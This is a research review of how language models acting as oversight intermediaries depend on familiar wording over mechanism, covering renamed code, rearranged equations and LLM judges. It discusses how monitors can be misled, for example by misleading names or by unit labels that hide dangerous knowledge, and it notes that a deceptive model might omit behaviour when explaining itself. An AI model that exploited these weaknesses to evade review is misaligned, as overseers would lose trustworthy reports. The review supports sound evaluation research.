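# When AI assistants mediate oversight: familiar vocabulary, transparent mechanisms and what gets judged safe

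## What it means to oversee an AI system through a language model

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it does and why, then deciding whether to use it, change it or switch it off. For most of the history of machine learning, people found this out themselves by reading the code or working through the fitted equation by hand. Many current systems are too large for that, so large language models (LLMs) now do part of the reading. LLMs are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. They take in source code, equations, the internal numbers of a neural network or the record of another system's reasoning, and produce a report in plain language. The LLM is then an intermediary, and the person overseeing the system often sees little besides its report.

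Some notations appear millions of times in a language model's training data and others hardly at all. The model may therefore describe a system well if the system uses familiar words and symbols, but badly if its form is unusual, even when its workings are fully open to inspection. If so, this could affect which designs people consider interpretable, and perhaps which they consider safe.

### From mechanism to decision

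The mechanism is the computation a system carries out, regardless of the names or format used to present it. Before anyone can read the mechanism, someone has to put it into a representation, such as an equation, a program, a table or a list of example texts. The intermediary reads the representation and writes an explanation. A person or another program then acts on the explanation, sometimes after reducing it to a score.

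In code review, for example, a programmer might change a payment program, a language model might summarise the change as "retries when the bank's server times out", and a colleague might approve it based on the summary. The mechanism here is what the program does when it runs, which may include charging some customers twice.

People also rely on language models to label the parts of a neural network. For example, a researcher collects the texts that most activate one unit, and a language model proposes the label "legal contracts". A colleague looking for dangerous knowledge in the network then skips that unit because the label sounds harmless.

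In an automated audit, the intermediary also gathers the evidence. An investigator agent, a language model with tools for questioning and probing another model, writes up its findings for a release team to read.

Each link can fail separately. The researcher's sample of texts may leave out half of what the unit responds to, the summary may misdescribe good code, and the release team may trust a verdict too much. Someone who sees only the final result cannot tell which of these failures occurred.

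### The case for an intermediary

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that explanation should be a conversation. In their "agentic interpretability", the model offers help unasked over many turns and keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, while the user builds up an understanding of the model. A one-shot explanation is written without knowing what the reader needs, so it succeeds only by luck or by being long enough to cover it, whereas a tutor can see where the student is stuck and adjust.

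In Kim and colleagues' proposal, the model under study usually does the explaining, but one of their examples is a full intermediary. They imagine a model that has learned from a project's whole history of experiments, code changes and failures, and that developers can question about their next step. They also value human understanding as a way of keeping up with systems that may develop concepts no person has. The position paper *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* reports that, in interviews, physicians and policymakers strongly preferred interactive explanations, particularly dialogues in natural language.

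Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive, and they think methods that examine the network's internals directly may suit high-stakes safety work better. As a partial remedy, they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers alter a model's internals while it explains itself, so that its explanation has to be consistent with what they observe. They also propose using language models as a cheaper substitute for the human side of the conversation during development. But a substitute that learned from much the same text as the explainer would probably find the same wording clear, and would miss cases where a person would disagree or the explanation was wrong.

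It is fine for the intermediary to use familiar words, since people want it to turn strange notation into ordinary language. But if it also reads strange notation less well than familiar words, people can't tell from its report, which is fluent either way.

### Transparency and legibility

This report distinguishes transparency from legibility because the word "interpretable" is often used for both. A mechanism is transparent if every step is available for inspection and someone could follow it from input to output, which depends on the system and what its makers disclose. Legibility is how well a given reader can answer questions about the mechanism from a given representation of it.

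Lipton (2016) made a similar point about human readers in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objecting to calling linear models and decision trees inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network, although nothing in it is hidden. The terms are still not used consistently. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to describe the learning procedure, for instance whether one can prove that training converges. Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, uses it for a mathematical process that is fully open from input to output, which is close to transparency in the sense used here.

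In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of a model's transparency and its number of features separately. Across four studies, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple pricing model. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its coefficients or a black box, but its predictions were the same in every version. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. A later analysis of the first two studies found that people who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worst at this. People who saw the coefficients were also less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment. This difference nearly disappeared when the researchers flagged the unusual apartments, which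 suggests that the detail had overloaded people's attention.

For a language model, legibility can also depend on what was in its training data. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system built to predict likely text should do better on likely tasks, inputs and outputs, even where likelihood ought not to matter. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable string of words and 13% when it was improbable. In their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...* (2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model scored higher but still did better on likely cases than on unlikely ones.

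Those models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses 80 programming problems that the best models solve every time in Python or JavaScript. In five deliberately odd languages, the models solved between 0 and 11% of the same problems. GitHub, the main public store of code, had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. But the benchmark tests writing code rather than reading it, and the languages are hard by design as well as rare, so we can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliarity.

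The problem of unfamiliar notation also shrinks a great deal once models have tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let agents run and debug their programs, and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages. In Brainfuck, it mostly did so by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this approach, it solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, compared with 79 when it could use Python. This suggests that the strongest agents handle an unfamiliar notation largely by working in a familiar one. An intermediary may therefore avoid much of the problem if it can execute what it is examining, but may not if it can only read it.

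### Scoring legibility

Researchers usually measure legibility by simulatability, which is whether the reader can predict what the system will do. Lipton defined it as a person's ability to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) also allows a reasonable margin of error. Testing people's predictions has an advantage over asking them whether an explanation is good. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five explanation methods and found that users' ratings of an explanation did not appear to predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's behavior.

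Researchers have since put language models in the human reader's place; Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, for instance, score a fitted model by the share of questions an LLM answers correctly from its printed text alone. In general form, for a representation R and n questions,

L(R) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ |aᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here aᵢ is the reader's answer to question i using only R, yᵢ is the system's true output, and ε is the tolerance. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is within the tolerance and 0 otherwise. For outputs that are words or categories, the answer must match exactly.

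The wording gap is the difference in score between two representations of the same mechanism:

G = L(R₁) − L(R₂)

Suppose a language model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about a pricing rule when the rule is written as an ordinary equation, and 30 of them when it is written in an obscure notation. Its scores are 0.90 and 0.60, a gap of 0.30. Both versions must contain everything needed to work out the answers, or the gap measures missing information. The result is also specific to this model. Another language model or a person might show no gap, or do better with the obscure notation.

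### The wording test and the mechanism test

A wording test describes the same mechanism in familiar and unfamiliar vocabulary. A language model that tracks the mechanism should give the same account of it both times. If its account is worse for the unfamiliar version, the model will underrate systems that are transparent but unfamiliar.

A mechanism test keeps a system's vocabulary but changes or removes its mechanism, so the intermediary's account of the system should change. If the account stays the same, the intermediary is responding to the vocabulary, and it will give false assurance about any system described in the right words. Passing a wording test is little evidence of passing a mechanism test, and vice versa. For example, an intermediary that called every program "clear and well structured" would pass a wording test, in which only the vocabulary changes and the account should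 stay the same, but it would fail a mechanism test.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, come close to running both. They gave models short and long programs in a small C-like language, together with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one variant, symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual operators and keywords, while the rules stayed otherwise the same. In another the familiar operators stayed but the rules exchanged their meanings, so that "+" meant subtract. Under the more fine-grained of two rule systems, the models got these percentages of programs right:

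| Model and programs | Usual symbols | Rare symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini, short | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| QwQ 32B, short | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long | 69 | 47 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini, long | 55 | 23 | 17 |

The two stronger models showed almost no wording gap on the short programs, which had a median of 19 lines, but gaps of 22 and 32 points on the long ones, which had a median of nearly 800. Swapped meanings lowered scores more than rare symbols did in every row. QwQ's fall from 98 to 7 is what one would expect from a model that keeps treating "+" as plus regardless of the rules, although a wrong answer alone does not prove that the model gave the answer that the old meaning would produce. These are 2025 models, and the task is predicting outputs, so the results are evidence about legibility and only indirect evidence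 about the explanations an intermediary would write.

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that intermediaries favour familiar vocabulary has three versions. The weakest is that vocabulary changes the explanations a language model writes. A stronger version is that it changes interpretability scores, so one design ranks above another because of its wording. The strongest is that it changes which systems people or programs judge safe.

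Evidence for a milder claim does not establish a stronger one. Two explanations can be worded differently and still support the same predictions. A score can change without changing the decision, because whoever decides may have other evidence or may ignore the score. In the apartment studies, for example, the people who could best simulate the open two-feature model did not make significantly better use of its advice. To establish the strongest claim, an experiment has to vary the wording and record the decision.

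### Rival causes

A wording gap can also come from things that have nothing to do with familiarity.

One possible explanation is length, because language models process text in chunks called tokens, and rare symbols take more of them. In the study by Thimmaiah and colleagues, the median long program grew from 9,183 tokens to 19,016 in the rare script. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore chose new symbols that take one token each. They also gave the models an easier task, which was to say whether a program runs or halts with an error, and which rule it broke. The models still did especially poorly with novel symbols and with swapped meanings, which weakens the length explanation, at least for the open-source models they tested.

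The amount of arithmetic readers must do can also affect the results of a wording test. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through models by hand and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Two inputs to the same decision tree might need 17 and 32 operations. People can therefore score lower on an unfamiliar representation just because it requires more steps. A fair wording test has to keep both the questions and the amount of calculation the same.

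The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that names carry real information. A reader can learn something true from a variable called `monthly_income`, and using that information is not a mistake. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time. Given only a task description and the class names, the models still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly.

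When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels like "Class_0", the best-scoring "explanation" revealed which class each label stood for but contained nothing about how the classifier worked. A wording test therefore needs a baseline in which the reader gets the names but no mechanism. If the reader scores almost as well on this baseline as with the mechanism included, the reader was not using the mechanism.

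## How language models handle equations in familiar and unfamiliar forms

The force F between two masses falls with the square of the distance r between them. Physics textbooks write this as F = k/r², where k is a constant for that pair of masses. The equation r = √(k/F) states the same law, solved for distance. With k = 36 and r = 3, the textbook form gives F = 36/9 = 4. Putting F = 4 into the rearranged form gives r = √9 = 3, the original distance.

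The textbook equation F = k/r² can be rearranged as r = √(k/F), and both forms are fully open to inspection. Every introductory physics course includes the first, but few people write down the second as a law in its own right. The rearranged form is slightly shorter, with four variables, numbers and operations on its right-hand side compared with five in the textbook form. If a language model does worse on the rearranged form, its length can't be the reason.

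### Rearranged physics equations

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rearranged a standard set of 100 equations from the Feynman Lectures on Physics in this way. The paper studies equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, in which a system has to find the formula behind a table of measurements. Language models did suspiciously well on the original equations. Their error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were reciting formulas from memory.

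To make recitation harder, the researchers picked one input of each equation, made it the new output, and solved the equation for it with algebra software. They kept only the versions that had an exact solution and removed data points outside the new equation's valid range. They kept the rearranged equations within the originals' range of lengths. GPT-4o then wrote a new description of each problem. This produced 111 problems.

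The benchmark comes close to testing the effect of wording, because it presents the same law and variables in a less familiar form. On average across the systems tested, the rearranged problems were substantially harder than original problems of the same length, even among the shortest equations.

Unfamiliarity may not account for the whole gap. The researchers discarded any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data, but they did not filter the original set this way, so part of the gap comes from the selection. Rearranging an equation also changes the numerical task. A system looking for r as a function of F has to fit a different curve from one looking for F as a function of r, and the new curve may be harder to fit for reasons unrelated to language. Running a search program without a language model on both versions would help to settle this, but the researchers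 compared only systems that use one.

Each system could call its language model 1,000 times per problem. LLM-SR has the model write candidate equations as short Python programs and then fits their constants to the data. LaSR has it describe patterns in successful equations, which then guide an evolutionary search. SGA combines the model's hypotheses with simulations. A "data-blind" baseline gave the model only the description of the problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the scores on the rearranged problems were:

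| System | Correct formula (%) | Within 10% on every test point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-blind prompting | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| SGA | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| LaSR | 6.3 | 50.5 |
| LLM-SR | 31.5 | 39.6 |

LLM-SR's 31.5% was the highest score for correct formulas with any of the three language models tested. LaSR made close predictions on half the problems but rarely found the correct formula, so the two columns measure different things. The data-blind score is low partly by design, because the filter removed problems that a model could solve from the description.

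### Scores in 2026

Published results with small models show only a slight improvement in finding correct formulas. In *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrain the language model during the search and penalise physically impossible formulas, such as those with mismatched units. Using Llama-3.1-8B, their system found the correct formula for 34.2% of the rearranged problems, compared with 30.6% for LLM-SR with the same model.

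Numerical closeness has improved much more. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) uses a mid-sized Qwen model to suggest building blocks to a conventional search program. The system came within 10% on 80.2% of the rearranged problems, up from the previous best of 50.5%. It scored 97% on the original Feynman equations by the same measure, still 17 points higher, although the selection effect applies here too. At a stricter tolerance of 1%, *L2G-SR* (2026) lists scores of 26 to 34% for several earlier systems running on models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

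*AutoSR* (2026) reports the correct formula, or an algebraically equivalent one, for all six rearranged problems it covers, with 6 to 16 minutes spent proposing formulas for each. Six selected problems can't represent the full set of 111, but they show that an unfamiliar form doesn't always prevent success. Wang and Ling and their colleagues got their results on the full set from small or mid-sized open models, so those results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

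*Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) excludes rearranged equations because they may retain clues from the model's training. It uses only the benchmark's other half, which adds invented terms to known scientific equations, and its best score for correct formulas there is 12.7%. If rearranged equations retain such clues, the performance gap between them and the originals understates the effect of a form that is truly new to the model.

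### Removing the names

*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the names of variables instead of rearranging the equations. It used 63 dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how quantities change over time, from a collection called ODEBench. Many of these are well-known equations from physics and biology. The study replaced all the names with generic labels such as x₀ and x₁ and removed domain terms from the prompts, but kept the structure of the numerical data intact.

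In a simple baseline test, separate from the LLM-ACES system, the open model Qwen3-32B received the best equation so far and its error in each of 100 rounds, then proposed new candidates. It exactly recovered 17 of the 63 ODEBench systems (27%) with the original names, but only 2 with generic labels. On 120 Feynman equations, it recovered 31 (26%), about the same rate as on ODEBench with the original names.

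Without the names, the model still fit the data reasonably well. Its error levelled off at about a ten-thousandth of the variance in the data, whereas with names it reached a near-perfect fit within a few rounds. The main effect of removing the names was that the model no longer found the exact form of the equation.

Removing the names takes away legitimate information about the domain as well as cues for reciting a memorised equation. A biologist who knows that x₀ is a population of rabbits and x₁ a population of foxes will try terms for breeding and predation first, even without having seen the equation. Both losses contribute to the fall from 17 to 2, which Abhyankar and colleagues attribute to memorisation, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

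The full LLM-ACES system did much better on the same anonymised data. Its language model only suggests operations to try, such as sines or exponentials. A search program fits candidate equations, and the system then collects new data where their predictions differ most. The system recovered the correct form of about 70% of the component equations, ignoring the values of constants. A version of the search program that collected new data but used no language model reached 62%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the baseline's exact recoveries, but they fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that tools help coding agents cope with unfamiliar languages.

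### Finding an equation and explaining one

These experiments measure how well language models find equations, not how well they explain them, and an intermediary usually receives the finished equation. A model that can't find r = √(k/F) in a table of numbers may have no trouble reading it, since that only requires dividing and taking a square root.

A direct test would show a model F = k/r² in one trial and r = √(k/F) in another, then ask the same questions in both, such as what the force is at a distance of 3 or what happens to the force when the distance doubles. None of the equation-discovery studies above does this. The most similar studies are tests in which a model computes outputs from a printed regression equation, and experiments that rename the variables in programs.

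*LLM-SRBench* contains incidental evidence about how well models read equations. To score the systems, Shojaee and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each proposed formula was equivalent to the true one, even if one was written as an equation and the other as a Python program. Its judgments matched those of human evaluators on 94.6% of a sample of 130 problems, so a 2024 model could usually recognise the same formula in different notations. But the figure pools all the formulas, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o did worse on the less familiar ones, and recognising a match is a narrower skill than explaining what a formula does.

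*From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations. Its system, MARICL, takes the cases that a conventional predictive model got most wrong and shows them to a language model. The language model writes a formula to correct these errors and an explanation in words, then revises both after seeing where the formula still fails.

On one dataset, the task was to predict how much protein a test-tube mixture of reagents would produce. The researchers ran MARICL with the correct reagent names, with generic labels such as "feat_0", and with the real names shuffled among the columns. R² is the share of the variation in yield that the predictions account for:

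| Version | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear model, no correction | 0.412 |
| Correction with the correct names | 0.648 |
| Correction with generic labels | 0.571 |
| Correction with shuffled names | 0.487 |

About two thirds of the improvement remained without names, but only about a third with wrong names. The correct names therefore gave the model useful information, and the wrong names misled it even though it had the data.

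In three of the five runs with shuffled names, the model also made biochemical claims that did not fit the actual reagents. In one of these, it described a synergy between NAD and spermidine and a levelling-off in the effect of folinic acid, as it had when the names were correct. But the columns labelled NAD and spermidine contained folinic acid and HEPES. This run amounts to a failed mechanism test, because the explanation stayed the same when the substances behind the names changed.

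A stronger model did well in a separate test where the variable names gave no clues. Rezaei and Krishnan generated data from an invented formula and told Claude Opus 5.5 only that the meanings of the variables were unknown. R² rose from 0.370 to 0.914 on average over two runs, and every correction the system kept included both of the hidden nonlinear terms. One of these was 2σ(3x₂x₅), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. In one run, Claude found the right mechanism but wrote it in a different notation, using tanh(1.5x₂x₅), which differs from the original term only by a constant, since 2σ(3u) = 1 + tanh(1.5u).

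### Language models as judges of formulas

Rezaei and Krishnan also asked three language models from different providers, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate MARICL's corrections against those of four other methods. EBM produces shape functions, curves that show how the prediction changes with each input, and can also model pairs of inputs together. PySR evolves a formula by trial and error. The third method adds a term for every pair of inputs, and the fourth is a small neural network.

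There were 40 items per method, covering eight datasets. Each judge saw an expression and a description in words, without being told which method had produced them, and gave scores from 1 to 5. The averages across the three judges were:

| Correction | Readability | Plausibility | Specificity | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARICL formula | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| EBM shape functions | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
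| All pairs of inputs | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| PySR formula | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Neural network | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The judges gave MARICL average scores that differed by at most 0.2 on each criterion, and they agreed on 84% of the comparisons between MARICL and its strongest rival. Rezaei and Krishnan acknowledge that models trained on broadly similar text may share biases, so this agreement doesn't establish that the ratings are right.

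PySR also produces algebraic formulas, but they scored below the shape functions on all four criteria, so a preference for algebra alone can't explain the ratings. PySR's formulas were deeply nested, which may have made them hard for the judges to follow, as it would for a person.

A preference for recognised patterns is harder to rule out, partly because it was built into the scoring instructions. "Plausibility" meant agreement with textbook knowledge, so a correct mechanism that no textbook contains could score badly. "Specificity" meant naming a particular form, such as an interaction or a threshold, which put curves and neural networks at a disadvantage. The accompanying text may also have affected the scores, because a language model had written MARICL's explanations as part of its method, while the other methods' outputs had to be put into words for the comparison.

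The judges responded to more than fluent wording. When they rated ten of the corrections with shuffled names, average plausibility fell from 3.9 to 2.4, while readability and specificity barely changed, at 4.2 and 3.9. At least one of these corrections gave the same explanation as the version with the correct names, so a judge could fault it only by checking the claims against the true reagents. On a larger set of 100 such corrections, individual judges flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true features. Two human raters, who were not experts in the field, flagged 80. The judges can therefore catch cases where a familiar explanation is attached to the wrong mechanism, but each missed at least 31 of the 100.

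Human raters scored MARICL's corrections within 0.3 of the language-model judges on every criterion, so the high ratings are not specific to language models. But neither group had to predict a correction's output, so the ratings don't measure simulatability.

The five methods also produced different corrections, so their mechanisms varied along with their formats. Researchers could separate the two by showing the judges a single correction in several forms. For instance, 0.25 × tanh(1.5u) equals 0.5 × σ(3u) − 0.25 for every value of u, and a table of values could show the same curve to any precision needed. If the judges found one version more plausible than the others, the preference could only come from its form.

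## How names shape language models' accounts of code

Code allows an unusually clean test of how wording affects a language model's explanations. A programmer can rename a program's local variables without changing what it does, as long as each new name replaces the old one everywhere. The computer uses these names only to tell one stored value from another, so the renamed program carries out the same steps in the same order. Rearranging an equation, by contrast, changes the calculation along with the wording.

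Changing some names breaks the program. A call to Python's built-in function `len` fails if the name is changed, and some programs look up their own variables by name while they run. Researchers therefore usually change only local names and then check that the program still behaves as before.

This function returns the average of a list of prices:

```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
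    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

With placeholder names, it becomes:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1 / len(var0)
```

And with misleading names:

```python
def highest_score(scores):
    best = 0
    for score in scores:
        best = best + score
    return best / len(scores)
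```

Given the numbers 2, 4 and 9, all three versions return 5, whereas a function that found the highest score would return 9. All three also fail on an empty list because they divide by zero.

Suppose a function calculates the average of a list of numbers. If it is named `average_price`, "calculates the average price" is a good summary. If it is named `func0`, a summary can only say "calculates the average of a list of numbers", since nothing in the code shows that the numbers are prices. If it is named `highest_score`, a careful reviewer would say that it calculates an average and add that the name is wrong. Renaming can therefore change what a summary says about the function's purpose, but "finds the highest score" would be false.

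### The Face/Off study

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on renamed code with a framework they call Face/Off. They used 600 samples from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with written descriptions. Each function had four versions: the original, one with names of similar meaning, one with placeholders such as `var0`, and one with misleading names taken from another, randomly chosen function.

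In one task, the model had to say whether a description matched the code. Half the descriptions did, so guessing would score 50%. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, fell from 78.3% with the original names to 57.2% with misleading ones. Most of the losses came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with the original names and 39% with misleading ones.

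Misleading names also lowered performance the most in the other tasks. In code search, where a model ranks functions by how well they fit a query, they roughly halved the score of OpenAI's text-embedding-3. In code completion, the model completed a function from its first lines, and the researchers ran the result against tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's success rate fell from 86% to 57% with misleading names, though it rose slightly, to 89%, with placeholders.

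All eight models that wrote summaries scored lower under every kind of renaming, but the scores came from a weak metric based on the words a summary shares with a human-written description. GPT-3.5 scored 18.8 on the original code and 15.0 when placeholders replaced the names. It also scored 15.0 when the researchers shuffled all the words and symbols of the original code, which suggests that the metric mostly rewards mentioning the right topic.

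Shen and colleagues also tested whether the models' errors matched the meaning of the misleading names. Models chose between a function's own description and the description of the function that had supplied the names. GPT-4o-mini was right 99% of the time with the original names, 99% with placeholders and 76% with misleading names. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 fell to 52%, close to guessing. Placeholders barely reduced the three stronger models' accuracy, so their errors with misleading names must have come from what those names meant. The models' written summaries also resembled the description of the function that supplied the names more than an unrelated description, though less than the correct one.

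In one code completion example, the function was meant to compute the average distance of numbers from their mean, and its first line computed the mean. When the function was named `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 continued it with code that counted odd and even numbers.

To warn the models, the researchers showed them worked examples with altered names and told them to swap all names for placeholders before answering. Some scores on misleading code improved, but none matched the scores on code with the original names. The researchers also trained smaller models on code with placeholders. This raised the summary score of one model, CodeT5, from 11.7 to 15.0 on misleading code but lowered it from 22.6 to 20.9 on the original code.

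The effect nearly disappeared in a control task, where models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that made the type clear without the variable's name. Across three models and 317 variables, renaming changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This suggests that models can disregard a name when the nearby code gives the answer. But the researchers renamed only one variable per sample in this task, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

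Shen and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but the newest models they tested date from 2024, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect today. The pattern they found agrees with earlier work. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists several previous renaming studies, including one from 2024 in which misleading names often did more harm than random ones.

### Names and purpose

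One reply to these results is that names carry real information, so models are right to use them. Shen and colleagues accept this, and object only when a name outweighs contrary evidence in the code. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels, the structure that determines what a program does and the names that convey what its author meant it to do.

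Their opening example is a program for the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o correctly described the game and its winning conditions when the code had its original names. After the researchers replaced the names, it described the program line by line as updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, and never mentioned a game.

To test this more widely, they had four models summarise programs from two collections. ClassEval contains realistic Python classes, which are bundles of related functions, and LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems. GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100. On ClassEval, all four models scored between 86 and 88 on whole classes that kept their original names. Without those names, DeepSeek V3 fell to 77, Qwen3-Coder to 72, Llama 4 Maverick to 66 and GPT-4o to 59. On LiveCodeBench, no model lost more than 6 points.

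The difference between the collections supports the reply. Contest solutions mostly use names of one or two letters, so renaming removes little, and the algorithm itself shows what the code is for. In ClassEval, the names convey much of the code's purpose, and a summary that omits it deserves a lower score if the reader wants to know the purpose. A skilled person might still recognise Minesweeper from a grid in which each mine adds one to its neighbours, so GPT-4o may have missed evidence that was in the code. Either way, anyone using these scores to compare designs would rank a well-named program above an otherwise identical one with poor names.

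### Predicting outputs without names

Names should make no difference when the task is to work out what a program returns. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this on complex programs from the same two collections, using four kinds of new names. Besides placeholders and misleading names, they used terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and look-alikes, which are strings of nearly identical characters. On 96 LiveCodeBench programs, the models predicted these percentages of outputs correctly, averaged over five runs:

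| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

Every kind of renaming lowered every model's score. Look-alike names lowered scores the most and misleading names fairly little, though one would expect the reverse if the models were following the names' meanings. Some of the loss is probably because similar strings are hard to tell apart, as they would be for a person. On 37 ClassEval programs, the results were less consistent, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

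Memorisation explains another part of the loss. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that should produce new outputs, and counted how often a model gave the old output from the published dataset. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this for 13 samples with the original names, 5 with look-alikes and 2 with misleading names, while DeepSeek V3 never did. Familiar names can apparently prompt some models to recall an answer, and when that happens, a correct prediction isn't evidence that the model followed the code.

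Tests on newer models give a mixed picture. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, used CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. They replaced the names with common ones from popular Python projects, which were unlikely to fit the new context. Separately, they rewrote the code in equivalent ways, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, or kept the code and changed the inputs. The percentages of correct predictions were:

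| Model | Original | New names | Rewritten code | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 79.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point from renaming, and the loss was not statistically significant, so a strong model can predict what short programs do almost regardless of the names in them. GPT-5.2 lost 23 points, but names don't seem to be the specific cause, because it lost nearly as much when only the inputs changed. Its score on the original inputs also fell to 76% when the researchers added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. These drops would fit a model that had memorised the published benchmark, although Spiess and colleagues did not test for that. They used the default settings, so GPT-5.2 might do better with more reasoning.

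A model can also understand a program and still repeat a wrong name. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 two programs containing wrong names and asked it to write cleaned-up versions. The model corrected the names in every test on readable code, but kept wrong names in every baseline run on heavily obfuscated code, which had been rewritten to be hard to follow without changing what it did. For one program, 15 of the 17 affected versions had a correct comment alongside a wrong name. Telling the model to check the names made no difference, but asking it to write the program from scratch removed most of the errors.

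This was a small study by one author, who scored the comments himself. But it matters when a model acts as an intermediary, because a colleague who skimmed the names in Claude's version would be misled even though the model had worked out what the code did.

### People and models on obfuscated code

If people made the same mistakes, the code would be as much to blame as the model reading it. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had 50 computer science undergraduates predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions using only pencil and paper. Each student answered 12 questions and saw only one version of any function.

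Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, then gave the same 20 functions to seven small language models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Two of these, both trained to reason before answering, were far more accurate than the rest. Their percentages of correct answers compare with the students' as follows. "Scrambled flow" means that the researchers obscured the order in which the program runs its steps:

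| Reader | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Scrambled flow | Uninformative names and scrambled flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |

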